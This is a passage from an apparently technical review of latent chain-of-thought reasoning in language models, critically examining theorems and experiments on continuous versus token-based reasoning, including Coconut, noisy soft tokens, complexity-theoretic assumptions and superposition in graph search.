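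If a model computes accurate probabilities, we can therefore count the solutions by multiplying the probabilities along any one of them and taking the reciprocal. For an answer of $m$ tokens, a relative error of about $\varepsilon/(2m)$ in each probability keeps the relative error in the count within $\varepsilon$. A deterministic model that did this for every formula would again provide an FPTAS.

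### Two small experiments

Xu and Sato trained models to count the satisfying assignments of DNF formulas. They taught the token model to write out one round of Karp and Luby's method (a sampled clause, an assignment and the result of the check), then averaged the results over many runs. They trained the looped transformer on 100,000 formulas and their counts, and it had to estimate each count directly, using up to 1,000 loops.

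The other task was to colour a graph with only three vertices at random, using five colours, so that no two neighbours had the same colour. The training data came from a process that starts with a valid colouring, repeatedly picks a random vertex and a random colour, and makes the change if the colouring stays valid. With enough colours, this process quickly approaches an even distribution over all valid colourings. The token model was trained on every proposed change, while the looped model was trained only on the final colouring. The token model's colourings were closer to an even distribution, and the looped model repeatedly produced colourings from a smaller subset.

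The colouring experiment can't be evidence for the theorem, because a deterministic model could do this task perfectly. If all three vertices are connected, the model only has to give each of the five colours a probability of 1/5 for the first vertex, each of the four remaining colours 1/4 for the second, and each of the last three 1/3 for the third. Sampling the answer tokens supplies all the randomness. A three-vertex graph has at most 125 valid colourings, so the model could even store them in a table. The looped model's failure is therefore due to training, and the missing record of intermediate changes may explain it. The counting experiment has a similar problem, since only the token model learned a method that was already known to work.

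### Noise in the vectors

Step 3 of the proof works because continuous chains are defined to be deterministic. The same step applies to a token chain that always picks the most probable token, so the theorem shows a difference between random and deterministic reasoning rather than between tokens and vectors.

A continuous chain could get random numbers in several ways. The prompt could contain random bits, or the model could write a few random tokens between its thoughts. Xu and Sato note that the original Coconut can mix tokens and vectors, but they consider only pure vector chains to keep the comparison clear. Noise could also enter the thoughts themselves. If each step adds a random number to one coordinate, the network can read a positive number as 1 and a negative number as 0. Continuous chains can already run any polynomial-time program, so with one random bit per step they could run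 any FPRAS. A computer with random numbers could also simulate the noisy chain. The separation between discrete chains and noisy continuous chains therefore disappears if both may take polynomially many steps.

Several recent methods add such noise to soft tokens. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LEPO*, start from the probabilities $\pi_k$ that the model gives to the tokens, and compute new weights

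$$z_k=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_k+\epsilon_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log\pi_j+\epsilon_j)/\tau\big)},\qquad \epsilon_k=-\log(-\log u_k),$$

where each $u_k$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The next input is the average of the token embeddings with the weights $z_k$. Suppose that B and C both have a probability of one half, and that the noise is 0.9 for B and 0.1 for C. With $\tau=1$, the mixture is 69% B and 31% C. With $\tau=0.1$, it is more than 99.9% B. This kind of noise, called Gumbel noise, has a useful property: the chance that token $k$ gets the largest weight is exactly $\pi_k$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the method therefore turns into ordinary token sampling.

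The main reason for adding the noise is reinforcement learning, which needs random choices so that it can make the successful ones more likely. In SofT-GRPO, as Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026), in *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, explain, training stores the noisy values $g_k=\log\pi_k+\epsilon_k$ and uses their log-likelihood,

$$\sum_k\Big[-(g_k-\log\pi_k)-e^{-(g_k-\log\pi_k)}\Big].$$

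It then adjusts the model to make the values from successful chains more likely. Zhou and colleagues instead use each noisy mixture from a successful chain as a target for the model's probabilities. Koriagin and colleagues replace the vocabulary during reasoning with 12,288 or 24,576 learned directions, depending on the model's size. The noise then acts on the weights of these directions, so the vectors no longer have to be mixtures of token embeddings.

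The table gives average scores on sets of maths problems. With 32 attempts, a problem counts as solved if at least one answer is right. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning, used here with ordinary tokens. Each model has its own set of tests, so only rows for the same model can be compared.

| Model | Method | One attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tokens, no further training | 21.2% | 64.0% |
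| | Tokens, GRPO | 43.5% | 67.6% |
| | Butt and colleagues' soft tokens | 43.3% | 62.3% |
| | LEPO | 45.3% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Tokens, no further training | 58.1% | 83.2% |
| | Tokens, GRPO | 61.3% | 82.4% |
| | SofT-GRPO | 61.4% | 85.2% |
| | Koriagin and colleagues' method | 57.3% | 86.2% |

Noisy vectors did about as well as random tokens, and some versions did slightly better with many attempts. With 32 attempts, LEPO beat GRPO on average across six test sets, but over three quarters of that lead comes from solving one more problem on each of three sets that have only 30 or 40 problems. The type of noise also seems to matter, because Butt and colleagues' method adds noise but did worse than GRPO with 32 attempts.

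On the DeepSeek model, Koriagin and colleagues' method scored lower with one attempt than the untrained model did with tokens, although their abstract claims that the method improves results for any number of attempts. They acknowledge that single answers can be less precise than with SofT-GRPO, and attribute the gain at 32 attempts to greater variety among the answers. None of these experiments tests approximate counting, so they don't show whether a trained model would use the noise to run a randomised algorithm.

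### Do algorithms need random numbers?

Step 4 of Xu and Sato's proof assumes that some problem has an FPRAS but no FPTAS. They describe this assumption as standard, but it conflicts with P = BPP, a conjecture that most complexity theorists accept. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability below 1/3. Open Problem Garden's *P vs. BPP* (2013) lists the conjecture as unproven, but notes that many problems in BPP have turned out to have deterministic algorithms.

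The main reason to believe the conjecture is that good pseudorandom generators probably exist. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that a given class of algorithms can't distinguish from a random one. If the seed has $c\log_2 n$ bits, there are only $n^c$ seeds, so a deterministic algorithm can try them all and take the majority answer, or the median if the answer is a number. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997 that suitable generators exist if some problem solvable in time $2^{O(n)}$ needs circuits of exponential size, which seems likely. Goldreich's *In a World of P=BPP* shows that any proof of the conjecture would essentially have to construct such generators.

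The conjecture is about yes-or-no questions and an FPRAS outputs a number, but a series of yes-or-no questions can pin down a number. To estimate $f(x)$, we can pick a threshold $t$ and ask whether $f(x)$ is at most $t$ or at least $(1+\varepsilon)t$. If it lies in between, either answer is acceptable. Running an FPRAS gives a correct answer with high probability. For example, suppose a formula has between 1 and $2^{30}$ satisfying assignments, and each threshold is 10% higher than the one before. Then there are about 218 thresholds, and a binary search finds the right one in about eight questions.

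A promise problem is a question for which some inputs allow either answer. If the conjecture holds for promise problems too, a deterministic algorithm can answer every question in the search, and each FPRAS gives an FPTAS. Goldreich uses this version of the conjecture and identifies a natural class of search problems that deterministic algorithms can solve if they can ask such questions. Moser (2002), in *P(APP) = P(prBPP)*, proves the closely related result that deterministic polynomial-time algorithms can solve the same problems whether they are given answers to promise problems in BPP or access to the real-valued functions that randomised machines can approximate.

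Xu and Sato's assumption is therefore incompatible with the promise version of P = BPP. If the assumption were true, every problem solvable in time $2^{O(n)}$ would have circuits much smaller than exponential for infinitely many input lengths. Nobody has ruled this out, so the theorem could still apply, but most complexity theorists would expect the assumption to be false. By contrast, most of them accept the premise of Xu and Sato's theorem in favour of vectors.

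If the conjecture is true, the advantage of random tokens would be that they can save steps. A deterministic chain that tries every seed repeats the computation for each one, which can multiply its length by a large polynomial.

### Separate weights for each length

The theorem also depends on using one set of weights for all input lengths. Leonard Adleman proved in 1978 that if each input length may have its own circuit, polynomial-size circuits can solve every problem in BPP without random numbers. His proof also works for approximate counting.

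There are at most $2^{1000}$ ten-clause formulas that can be written in 1,000 bits. An FPRAS can reduce its failure probability $\delta$ on each formula to $2^{-1001}$, because its running time grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$. For an error of 10%, this takes about 2.1 million samples instead of 16,000. The probability that a random string of coin flips fails on at least one formula is then at most $2^{1000}\times2^{-1001}=1/2$, so at least half of all strings give a good estimate for every formula of this length. Building one of these strings into the model's weights removes the need to flip coins.

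This argument doesn't depend on any conjecture. Continuous chains with polynomial width and separate weights for each length can approximate everything that has an FPRAS, to any fixed accuracy. Xu and Sato use these chains in their theorem on circuit depth, but their counting theorem uses a single set of weights for all lengths. Their two separations therefore concern different models, and the separation in favour of tokens is false for the model used in the separation in favour of vectors.

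### Rounding to the nearest token

The other advantage claimed for tokens is that they remove small errors. Suppose a model is counting upwards and the vector for 7 comes out slightly wrong, as if it stood for 7.1. A token chain picks the closest token, "7", and the next step starts from that token's exact embedding. A continuous chain may pass 7.1 on. If every step adds an error of 0.1, the count is off by 1 after ten steps.

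*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) formalises this error correction. It calls noise in the token scores sub-decisional if it doesn't change which token has the highest score. Its first theorem on errors is that such noise never changes the final token of a discrete chain. This follows almost directly from the definition, because noise that changes no choice leaves the chain the same. The theorem doesn't bound how often noise is large enough to change a token. When it is, rounding makes the error worse, because the next step starts from the exact embedding of a wrong token.

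For continuous chains, they assume that each thought is a function of the previous one, $h_k=f(h_{k-1})$, and that every step adds independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each of the $d$ coordinates. They also assume that $f$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that it never increases the distance between two vectors by more than a factor of $L$. After $M$ steps, they give the expected squared error as

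$$\mathbb{E}\,\|E_M\|^2=\frac{1-L^{2M}}{1-L^2}\,d\sigma^2 .$$

The table expresses this error as a multiple of the noise added in a single step.

| $L$ | After 6 thoughts | After 100 thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 6 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 10.2 | About 900 million |

Errors are a serious problem if the function enlarges them at every step, but their total quickly levels off if it shrinks them. Zou and colleagues write that errors accumulate even for stable functions, but with $L=0.5$ the total never exceeds 4/3 of one step's noise.

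The equation should also be stated as an upper bound, because a Lipschitz constant is the most a function can stretch distances, and most functions stretch them less in most places. The bound can be far too high when a network rounds its own vectors. For example, a function of one number might return 0 below 0.4 and 1 above 0.6, with a straight line in between. Its Lipschitz constant is 5, so after six steps the formula predicts a squared error about ten million times that of a single step. But if the correct value is 0 or 1 and the noise stays below 0.4, the function removes all the earlier errors at every step, leaving only the latest noise.

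The threshold in Zhu and colleagues' graph search does this kind of rounding, so a continuous chain can correct its errors without tokens. But training has to find weights that do the rounding, whereas a token chain rounds automatically each time it chooses a token.

Choosing a token also removes less noise than the theorem assumes. The next input is exact, but the model can still attend to the keys and values it stored in earlier passes, and any noise in those remains.

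### Exploring and executing

Zou and colleagues want to explain why Coconut beats a discrete chain on ProsQA, which requires search, and loses on GSM8K, which requires arithmetic. They argue that both results depend on how certain the model is at each step. Their measure is the Symbolic Index $\mathcal{I}$, the probability of the most likely next token. The second most likely token has a probability of at most $1-\mathcal{I}$, so the gap between the two scores is at least

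$$\log\frac{\mathcal{I}}{1-\mathcal{I}}.$$

For $\mathcal{I}=0.99$ the gap is at least 4.6, so it takes a lot of noise to change the choice. For $\mathcal{I}=0.6$ the guaranteed gap is only 0.4. Below 0.5, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing, but the gap can still be large. If one token has a probability of 40% and sixty others have 1% each, the gap is 3.7.

To measure exploration, Zou and colleagues suppose that $B$ next steps are valid and that an ideal explorer gives each of them the same probability. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model's probabilities $p_i$ match this even distribution $q$ and grows as they move away from it:

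$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac1B\log\frac{1}{B\,p_i}.$$

They have separate theorems for the two kinds of chain. For tokens, they assume that the probabilities come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random probabilities, with a total concentration $\kappa$. They prove that the divergence grows without limit as $\kappa$ increases, like $\frac{B-1}{B}\log\kappa$. But a large $\kappa$ doesn't by itself favour one option. If the parameters for all the options grow together, the probabilities become more even. The formula fits the case where only one option's parameter grows. The conclusion that token models stop exploring therefore depends on the assumption that they become certain.

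The theorem for Coconut puts a finite upper bound on the divergence but doesn't give the bound's value. The proof treats each stage of Coconut's training as a compression problem, known as an information bottleneck, in which a thought must keep little information about the earlier reasoning steps but as much as possible about the later ones. Any model, including an ordinary token model, has a finite divergence if it gives every valid option some probability, so the contrast between Coconut and token models comes from letting $\kappa$ go to infinity for tokens only.

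The central theorem combines certainty and exploration in one inequality:

$$D(q\,\|\,p)\;\ge\;\log B+\mathcal{I}\log\mathcal{I}+(1-\mathcal{I})\log\frac{1-\mathcal{I}}{B-1}.$$

This inequality is not true in general. Suppose there are ten options, one with a probability of 50% and nine with about 5.6% each. The right-hand side is 0.51, but the divergence is 0.37. The right-hand side correctly bounds the reverse divergence, $D(p\,\|\,q)$. The qualitative conclusion still holds, because a model that is more certain of one option is further from an even distribution under either measure.

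That conclusion depends on defining exploration as an even spread of probability over the next tokens, which makes exploration the opposite of certainty. Zhu and colleagues' graph search explores and still executes precisely, since each thought gives equal weight to all the vertices found so far and includes no wrong ones. A model that reasons in tokens can also explore by sampling many chains, each of which is certain at every step. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this, but restrict their analysis to single chains.

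### Measurements on GPT-2

Zou and colleagues used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to compare a discrete chain with a Coconut model with six continuous thoughts. Coconut's Symbolic Index was between 0.2 and 0.5 on GSM8K and below 0.6 on ProsQA, whereas they put it close to 1 for the discrete chain. They take the low values as a sign that the model keeps several options open. However, a Coconut thought goes straight back into the model without having to predict a token, so a low value may only mean that the output layer can't decode the thought.

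They also added Gaussian noise to both models. The discrete chain's accuracy stayed the same under weak noise and then fell sharply, while Coconut's fell steadily from the start. Coconut tolerated the noise better on ProsQA than on GSM8K. These results are expected if choosing a token rounds away small errors and if arithmetic needs more exact vectors than search does. But in the discrete chain they added the noise to the vector just before the choice of a token, where rounding can remove it, while in Coconut they added it to the hidden states that carry the reasoning forward. The experiment confirms that rounding removes small errors, but it doesn't measure how much noise either model has in normal use. Without added noise, a trained model's errors come from the hardware's limited numerical precision and from imperfect weights, and the errors from imperfect weights may not behave like independent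 random noise.

Results from *MUX* also make it unlikely that accumulated noise explains Coconut's weakness at arithmetic. Like Coconut, MUX feeds hidden vectors back without rounding them to tokens, yet GPT-2 trained this way did better on GSM8K than with a discrete chain. Better training targets were therefore enough to close the gap.

Zou and colleagues' last two theorems concern training. Coconut's training starts with a written chain of thought and replaces its steps with vectors in stages. Hao and colleagues report that without these stages, Coconut's accuracy on ProntoQA falls from 99.8% to 52.4%. Zou and colleagues treat the training as imitation of an expert that produces ideal thoughts. If the model learns from its own thoughts, and these succeed less often than the expert's by some fixed margin, its success rate stays below the expert's however much data it has. If it learns from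 $n$ of the expert's thoughts, the gap shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log n/n}$.

The paper concludes that training in stages is theoretically necessary, but its theorems show only that imitating good examples works better than imitating bad ones. It assumes that training in stages supplies the expert's thoughts and that direct training can't. The drop in accuracy supports these assumptions for Coconut, but it doesn't rule out other ways of training a model to reason in vectors.

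Masked diffusion models can keep random choices and rounding without giving up the parallel computation that a wide vector allows, because they sample many tokens in one step. Xu and Sato therefore suggest extending their analysis to these models.

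## What small models learn when trained to reason in vectors

Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch to see whether gradient descent finds weights like those of their hand-built graph search. The trained model has two layers, like the hand-built one. It has a width of 768 and eight attention heads per layer.

The training data came from ProsQA. Zhu and colleagues gave every vertex its own token and kept only questions whose answer lies three or four edges from the start, which left 14,785 questions for training and 419 for testing. The average graph has about 23 vertices and 36 edges.

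Each question comes with one correct path, and training goes through it in stages. In stage 1, the model produces one continuous thought and must predict the first vertex on the path. In stage 2, it produces two thoughts and must predict the second vertex, and so on. Once the stage number exceeds the path's length, the model produces one thought per connection, reads the answer marker and predicts the answer. Each stage lasts 25 of the 300 epochs (passes through the training data), so the model spends most of its training predicting the final answer.

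The trained model answered nearly all the test questions correctly, where guessing would get 50%. A two-layer token model that learned to write out the path got about 75% right, no better than a model with no chain of thought. With twelve layers, the token model reached 83%.

### What the thoughts contain

The trained model's first layer follows the construction. In the example Zhu and colleagues show, each edge marker puts nearly all its attention on the edge's own source and target. To see what the thoughts hold, they took the dot product of each thought with the embedding of every vertex. The table averages their three training runs. After n thoughts, a vertex is "reachable" if it is at most n connections from the start. The frontier is part of the reachable set and includes the vertex on the given path.

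| Vertices | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reachable | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| Reachable | 3.64 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Frontier | 5.20 | 2.59 | 2.02 | 2.23 |
| On the given path | 6.59 | 4.85 | 5.96 | 9.35 |

The reachable vertices stand out at every step, so the thoughts are superpositions of those vertices, though the weights are far from equal. In the fourth thought, the vertex on the correct path scores more than four times the frontier average, which includes that vertex.

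Attention in the second layer changes in the same way. Zhu and colleagues added up the attention each edge receives from all eight heads. At step 1, an edge from a reachable vertex gets 2.12 on average and any other edge gets 0.04, a ratio of about 50. At step 4 the averages are 0.29 and 0.12, while the edge on the correct path gets 2.23. Scores for edges from reachable vertices also vary a lot at this step, with a standard deviation of 0.66. By then the model behaves more like a search that has nearly settled on one branch than like a breadth-first search. One likely reason is that the fourth vertex on a four-step path is the answer. The prompt lists it as one of two candidates, so the model could compare the frontier with the candidates.

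In a variant of the training, the target at each stage was a random frontier vertex instead of the one on the correct path. This model also reached nearly perfect accuracy, and its thoughts weighted the vertices similarly. The preference for the correct branch therefore doesn't seem to depend on training the model on the correct path. Training on the final answer, which both versions include, could be enough to produce it.

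The original model also gives extra weight to frontier vertices that are not on the correct path, even though they were never its training targets. If a model can't tell which branch is correct, it gets the lowest loss by spreading its probability over all the plausible ones.

### One correct path or a written-out search

As in Gozeten and colleagues' sum task, the token model has to solve the problem before it writes anything, because the right first vertex depends on what lies three or four connections away. *Emergence of Superposition* calls this global planning. The continuous model needs only local search, finding the vertices one connection further on. The 75% therefore mainly measures how well two layers can plan a path. This would also explain why the chain was no better than no chain.

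Local search can also be enough for a token model if it learns to write out the search instead of the path. Listing every vertex once would take at most about 23 tokens on an average graph here, compared with three or four continuous thoughts. Zhu and colleagues report no baseline of this kind, but other experiments suggest that it would do well. In experiments by Amiri and colleagues and by Xu and Sato, token models reached perfect accuracy on graphs with over 30 vertices once their chains were long enough. Zhu and colleagues' comparison is good evidence that vectors save steps, but not that tokens fail at this task.

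The choice of training settings matters as well. *Emergence of Superposition* reports what happens to the continuous model when one setting changes at a time:

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (two layers, width 768) | 98.8% |
| Twelve layers | 67.4% |
| Width 384 | 62.0% |
| Learning rate doubled | 58.1% |
| Learning rate halved | 62.1% |

At least two of these models failed because of how they were trained. With half the learning rate and a longer first stage, the two-layer model reached 97.0%, and the twelve-layer continuous model rose from 67% to 99.6%. The narrow model was probably wide enough too, since Zhu and colleagues' construction needs only 84 coordinates for a graph with 23 vertices, plus some for the position. The twelve-layer token model may also be able to exceed its 83% with better training settings.

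### Why training keeps several branches alive

*Emergence of Superposition* also offers a theory of how training produces these thoughts, using a model simplified to a single learnable number. It assumes that the first layer has already learned its copying and that the current thought holds the $K$ vertices found so far with equal weights. The second layer has attention without softmax and no feed-forward part.

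The remaining number, $\mu$, is the index-matching logit. It measures how strongly a thought attends to an edge whose source it contains. Write $d_v$ for the number of edges that lead to $v$ from vertices in the thought, and $[v\text{ found}]$ for 1 if $v$ is itself in the thought and 0 otherwise. The score of $v$ as the next vertex is then

$$\xi_v=\frac{[v\text{ found}]+\mu\,d_v}{\sqrt K}.$$

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_v$, and training raises the probability of the next vertex on the given path, $q$. For training on randomly relabelled copies of one graph with $n$ vertices, the paper derives how $\mu$ changes over time:

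$$\frac{d\mu}{dt}=\frac{\alpha}{n\sqrt K}\Big(d_q-\sum_v p_v\,d_v\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The sum is the average number of incoming edges of a vertex drawn from the model's own predictions. So $\mu$ grows as long as the correct vertex has more incoming edges than this average. At the start, $\mu$ is zero and much of the probability goes to vertices with no incoming edges from the thought, so the average is low. As $\mu$ grows, the predictions shift towards vertices with many incoming edges and the average rises. Growth stops when the average reaches $d_q$.

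Suppose r leads to a and b, both of which lead to c, and a also leads to d. A separate edge runs from e to f. The first thought holds r, a and b, and the correct next vertex is d. One edge enters d and two enter c. At $\mu=0$ the average is 0.70, which is less than 1, so $\mu$ grows. It settles at about 1.15, where c is 1.9 times as probable as d. If $\mu$ reached 10, c would be about 320 times as probable as d, and the model would have almost ruled out the correct vertex. If the path went through c instead, $d_q$ would be 2. The average is always below 2, so $\mu$ would grow forever.

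The same holds in general. If some vertex has more incoming edges than the correct one, $\mu$ settles at a finite value. If the correct vertex has the most, or ties for the most, $\mu$ grows without limit, at least logarithmically. The paper argues that a bounded $\mu$ keeps several branches active because it is large enough for the model to follow edges but too small for it to commit entirely to the vertex with the most incoming edges.

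The argument is weaker for thoughts than for token probabilities, because a continuous thought doesn't pass through the output softmax. In the simplified model, c has exactly twice the weight of d in the next thought for every positive $\mu$, so d remains in the thought even when $\mu$ is large. In a real transformer, a large $\mu$ could push d out, because softmax attention magnifies differences in weight.

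#### Measuring the logit during training

To check the theory, the same researchers trained another two-layer model on the ProsQA questions, with the vertices relabelled at random. As a stand-in for $\mu$, they tracked the gap between the attention scores of edges that leave the frontier and those of other edges. During the first stage, which they extended to 150 epochs, the gap for the first thought rose for about 125 epochs, then levelled off at around 60. When stage 2 began, the second thought developed a gap in far fewer epochs. The third and fourth thoughts did too, although the model had not yet trained on more than two. The model's final accuracy was 96.2%.

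They also considered a loss that rewards probability on any reachable vertex. The theory predicts that $\mu$ never stops growing under this loss, because the model can always move a little more probability away from the unreachable vertices. In the experiment, the loss rewarded any vertex on the frontier, since otherwise the model could keep predicting the start. The gap grew much faster than before and showed no sign of levelling off after 150 epochs.

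But this model scored 99.0%, higher than the model whose gap stayed bounded. A bounded logit is evidently not necessary for the search to work on graphs of this size.

The plateau at the first thought also doesn't quite fit the theorem. In the theory, the first thought starts from r alone, so every neighbour of r has exactly one incoming edge and the correct vertex ties for the most incoming edges. In that case, $\mu$ should keep growing. The growth could be too slow to notice, or something the theory leaves out, such as softmax attention or the penalty on large weights in training, could have stopped it.

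To produce the final answer, the model adds the candidates to the last thought, as in the construction. The theory describes this step with two numbers, the weight on the last thought and the size of the bonus given to the candidates, and predicts that both grow forever while their ratio stabilizes. In training, both rose quickly and levelled off after about five epochs, perhaps because the thoughts were still changing at the same time. The models also learned three different attention routes for the candidate bonus, only one of which matches the theory.

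### Paths longer than those in training

The third and fourth thoughts show that a learned search step can carry over to later steps, but the test questions were no longer than the training questions. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) tested a small looped transformer on much longer paths. The model updates one vector per vertex in every loop, so it doesn't produce continuous thoughts in Coconut's sense. A mask lets each vertex attend only to itself and its neighbours in the graph, so information can cross at most one edge per loop.

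The model was trained on yes-or-no reachability questions with paths of one to five edges, using five to eight loops. With enough loops, it answered every question correctly on paths of up to eight edges. With one loop fewer than the path had edges, it did no better than chance, as the mask guarantees. At ten edges, it fell to chance however many loops it had. An ordinary transformer with four times as many parameters and a fixed number of layers scored 77% at six edges and was at chance from eight edges on.

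Ten loops are enough to carry information across ten edges, so the mask can't explain the failure at that distance. Chen attributes it to the model's capacity. Widening the model from its original 128 raised accuracy on ten-edge paths to an average of 84% over five runs at width 256, and to between 88% and 100% in each run at width 384. No model did better than chance at twelve edges. The models had learned to search only up to a certain distance, which doesn't count as learning reachability by the standard of expressive power.

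Such models fail more suddenly on some tasks than on others. Chen trained a similar model, without the mask, to evaluate nested true-or-false expressions up to eight levels deep. Its accuracy declined slowly with depth and was still above 90% at fourteen levels.

Most of the models were rewarded only for giving the right answer after the last loop. Chen's other main finding is that also rewarding the right answer after every loop, even with a small weight, made the model of width 256 fall back to chance on ten-edge paths. That model was already right on about 65% to 70% of twelve-edge paths after a single loop, when information could have crossed at most one edge. It must have been using some statistical cue, such as the number of edges in the graph.

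This is consistent with the success of Coconut's training in stages, which also sets a target for each step, because the targets differ. In Coconut's stages, the target is a vertex that the search can reach by that step, whereas Chen's extra reward is for a final answer that the model cannot yet have computed.

### A running score for each expert

Graph search only needs a vector to record which vertices belong to a set, but other tasks also need it to record amounts. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (Anand, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that makes a decision each round and learns from the result. At the end of a round, the model applies a linear map to its output and adds that to a stored vector, which it reads at the start of the next round. It can then discard the earlier rounds.

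One of their tasks is to predict a yes-or-no outcome from the advice of several experts. The weighted majority algorithm gives each expert a weight and multiplies it by a constant $e^{\eta}$ whenever that expert is right. Its prediction is the share of the total weight behind "yes". In Anand and colleagues' construction, the stored vector is

$$z=\sum_i (\log w_i)\,u_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of expert $i$ and $u_i$ its embedding. Multiplying a weight then becomes adding $\eta$ to one coordinate. To make a prediction, the model uses $z$ as an attention query and the expert embeddings as keys. The softmax undoes the logarithms, so each expert's advice counts exactly in proportion to its weight.

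If $e^{\eta}=2$ and the first of three experts has been right three times and the other two once each, their weights are 8, 2 and 2. If the first then says yes and the others say no, the model predicts yes with probability 8/12, or two thirds. Two layers are enough for any number of rounds, but the width must grow with the number of experts.

Anand and colleagues then trained a two-layer model of width 64 on sequences of up to 200 rounds with four experts. The loss covered only the predictions, not the stored vector. They tested it over 1,000 rounds and measured its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best single expert:

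| Learner | Regret after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| Trained model, continuous state | −21.1 |
| Trained model, state is one token | 146.1 |
| Weighted majority | 4.9 |
| Bayesian learner | −27.9 |

A linear probe could read each expert's total number of mistakes almost perfectly from the vector ($R^2=1.00$), but could not read it from the token at all. The vector holds the same information as in the construction, but the model uses it differently. Some experts were wrong more often than right, and the model had learned to count their advice in reverse, as the Bayesian learner does. On data for which weighted majority with $e^\eta=4$ is the best method, the model's probabilities differed from that algorithm's by only 0.0015 on average.

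The second task is Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each situation. The construction stores one vector per action, with the values as coefficients. A trained four-layer vector model chose the same action as the algorithm on 87% of steps, compared with 46% for the token model. When the models' own choices determined the actions taken, the vector model obtained 44% of the best possible reward and the token model 34%, compared with 55% for the algorithm and 29% for random actions.

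The token models in these comparisons could store very little between rounds. With four experts, the construction's vocabulary has ten tokens, so a one-token state holds 3.3 bits. Four counts between 0 and 200 have about 1.6 billion combinations, which take 31 bits to store. Any model limited to one such token per round has to lose most of the information it has seen, so the experiment shows that a larger state helps, but not that the state must be continuous.

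Anand and colleagues found similar evidence when they gave the expert task to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, without telling it which algorithm to use. When the model could write itself a short note after every round, its regret fell significantly, and the notes recorded how often each expert had been right. The small continuous model still had lower regret. Anand and colleagues add that the notes get longer with more experts, while the construction always needs only one vector, but that vector must get wider.

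## Whether pretrained language models use the extra capacity

The models in the previous section learned graph search starting from random weights. A pretrained language model has been trained only on token embeddings as input, and it may already have a quicker way to find the answer. Coconut's original experiments in 2024 gave the first evidence that pretrained models can search in vectors.

### Coconut's first results

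In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 in stages, starting with ordinary written chains of thought. At stage $k$, they replaced the first $k$ written steps with continuous thoughts, using one per step for logic puzzles and two per step for maths. The loss covered only the remaining text, so a thought only had to help predict that text and did not have to encode the step it replaced. By the last stage, no written reasoning was left.

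The table gives their results as percentages of correct answers. Pause tokens are blank tokens, like those used for padding.

| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| No chain | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| In stages, with pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| In stages, with nothing instead of thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

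On ProsQA, Coconut scored almost 20 points higher than written chain of thought and generated 14 tokens instead of 49, counting each continuous thought as a token. On GSM8K, it scored about nine points lower.

Pause tokens add no sequential steps, yet with the same staged training they came within half a point of Coconut on ProsQA. Nearly all of the gain on ProsQA therefore came from the training schedule, and Hao and colleagues suggest that computational capacity may not be what limits models on the two logic tasks. GSM8K gives better evidence that feeding vectors back helps, because continuous thoughts beat pause tokens there by ten points.

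Hao and colleagues looked for parallel search by stopping the chain after one or two thoughts and making the model write out the rest. In one puzzle, four concepts are one step from the start. After one thought, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to one of them, "lempus". After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from another of the four. They conclude that the first thought had kept several branches open, as a breadth-first search does. Across the test set, the probabilities were spread over several concepts after the first thought and more concentrated after the second.

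This evidence may not show parallel search, because any language model spreads its probability over several words when more than one is plausible, whether or not it is exploring each one. A model that computed the answer in one pass but had several plausible ways to write out the path could produce the same pattern. Parallel search has nevertheless become a common explanation of why continuous thoughts might help, although *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) presents it only as a hypothesis.

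### Soft tokens without extra training

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) looked for superposition in language models with no extra training, fine-tuned language models, and small models trained from scratch. They counted a vector as a superposition if it encoded a distribution over several candidate continuations. They read the vectors with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a vector from any layer to get token probabilities.

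The first setting used Soft Thinking on QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. At all five layers tested, the entropy of QwQ-32B's token probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, was almost the same with soft tokens as with ordinary ones. It should have been higher with soft tokens if the model kept several options open. Replacing single soft tokens with their most probable token, while leaving the rest of the chain alone, hardly changed the vectors inside the network. Their average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means the same direction.

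These soft tokens had little superposition to begin with. In QwQ-32B, the entropy of the mixing weights averaged 0.18 nats, the same as a mixture of two tokens in which one gets about 96% of the weight. When the weights were more even, the mixture was often between punctuation or formatting choices, such as "(" and "{", which do not represent different lines of reasoning.

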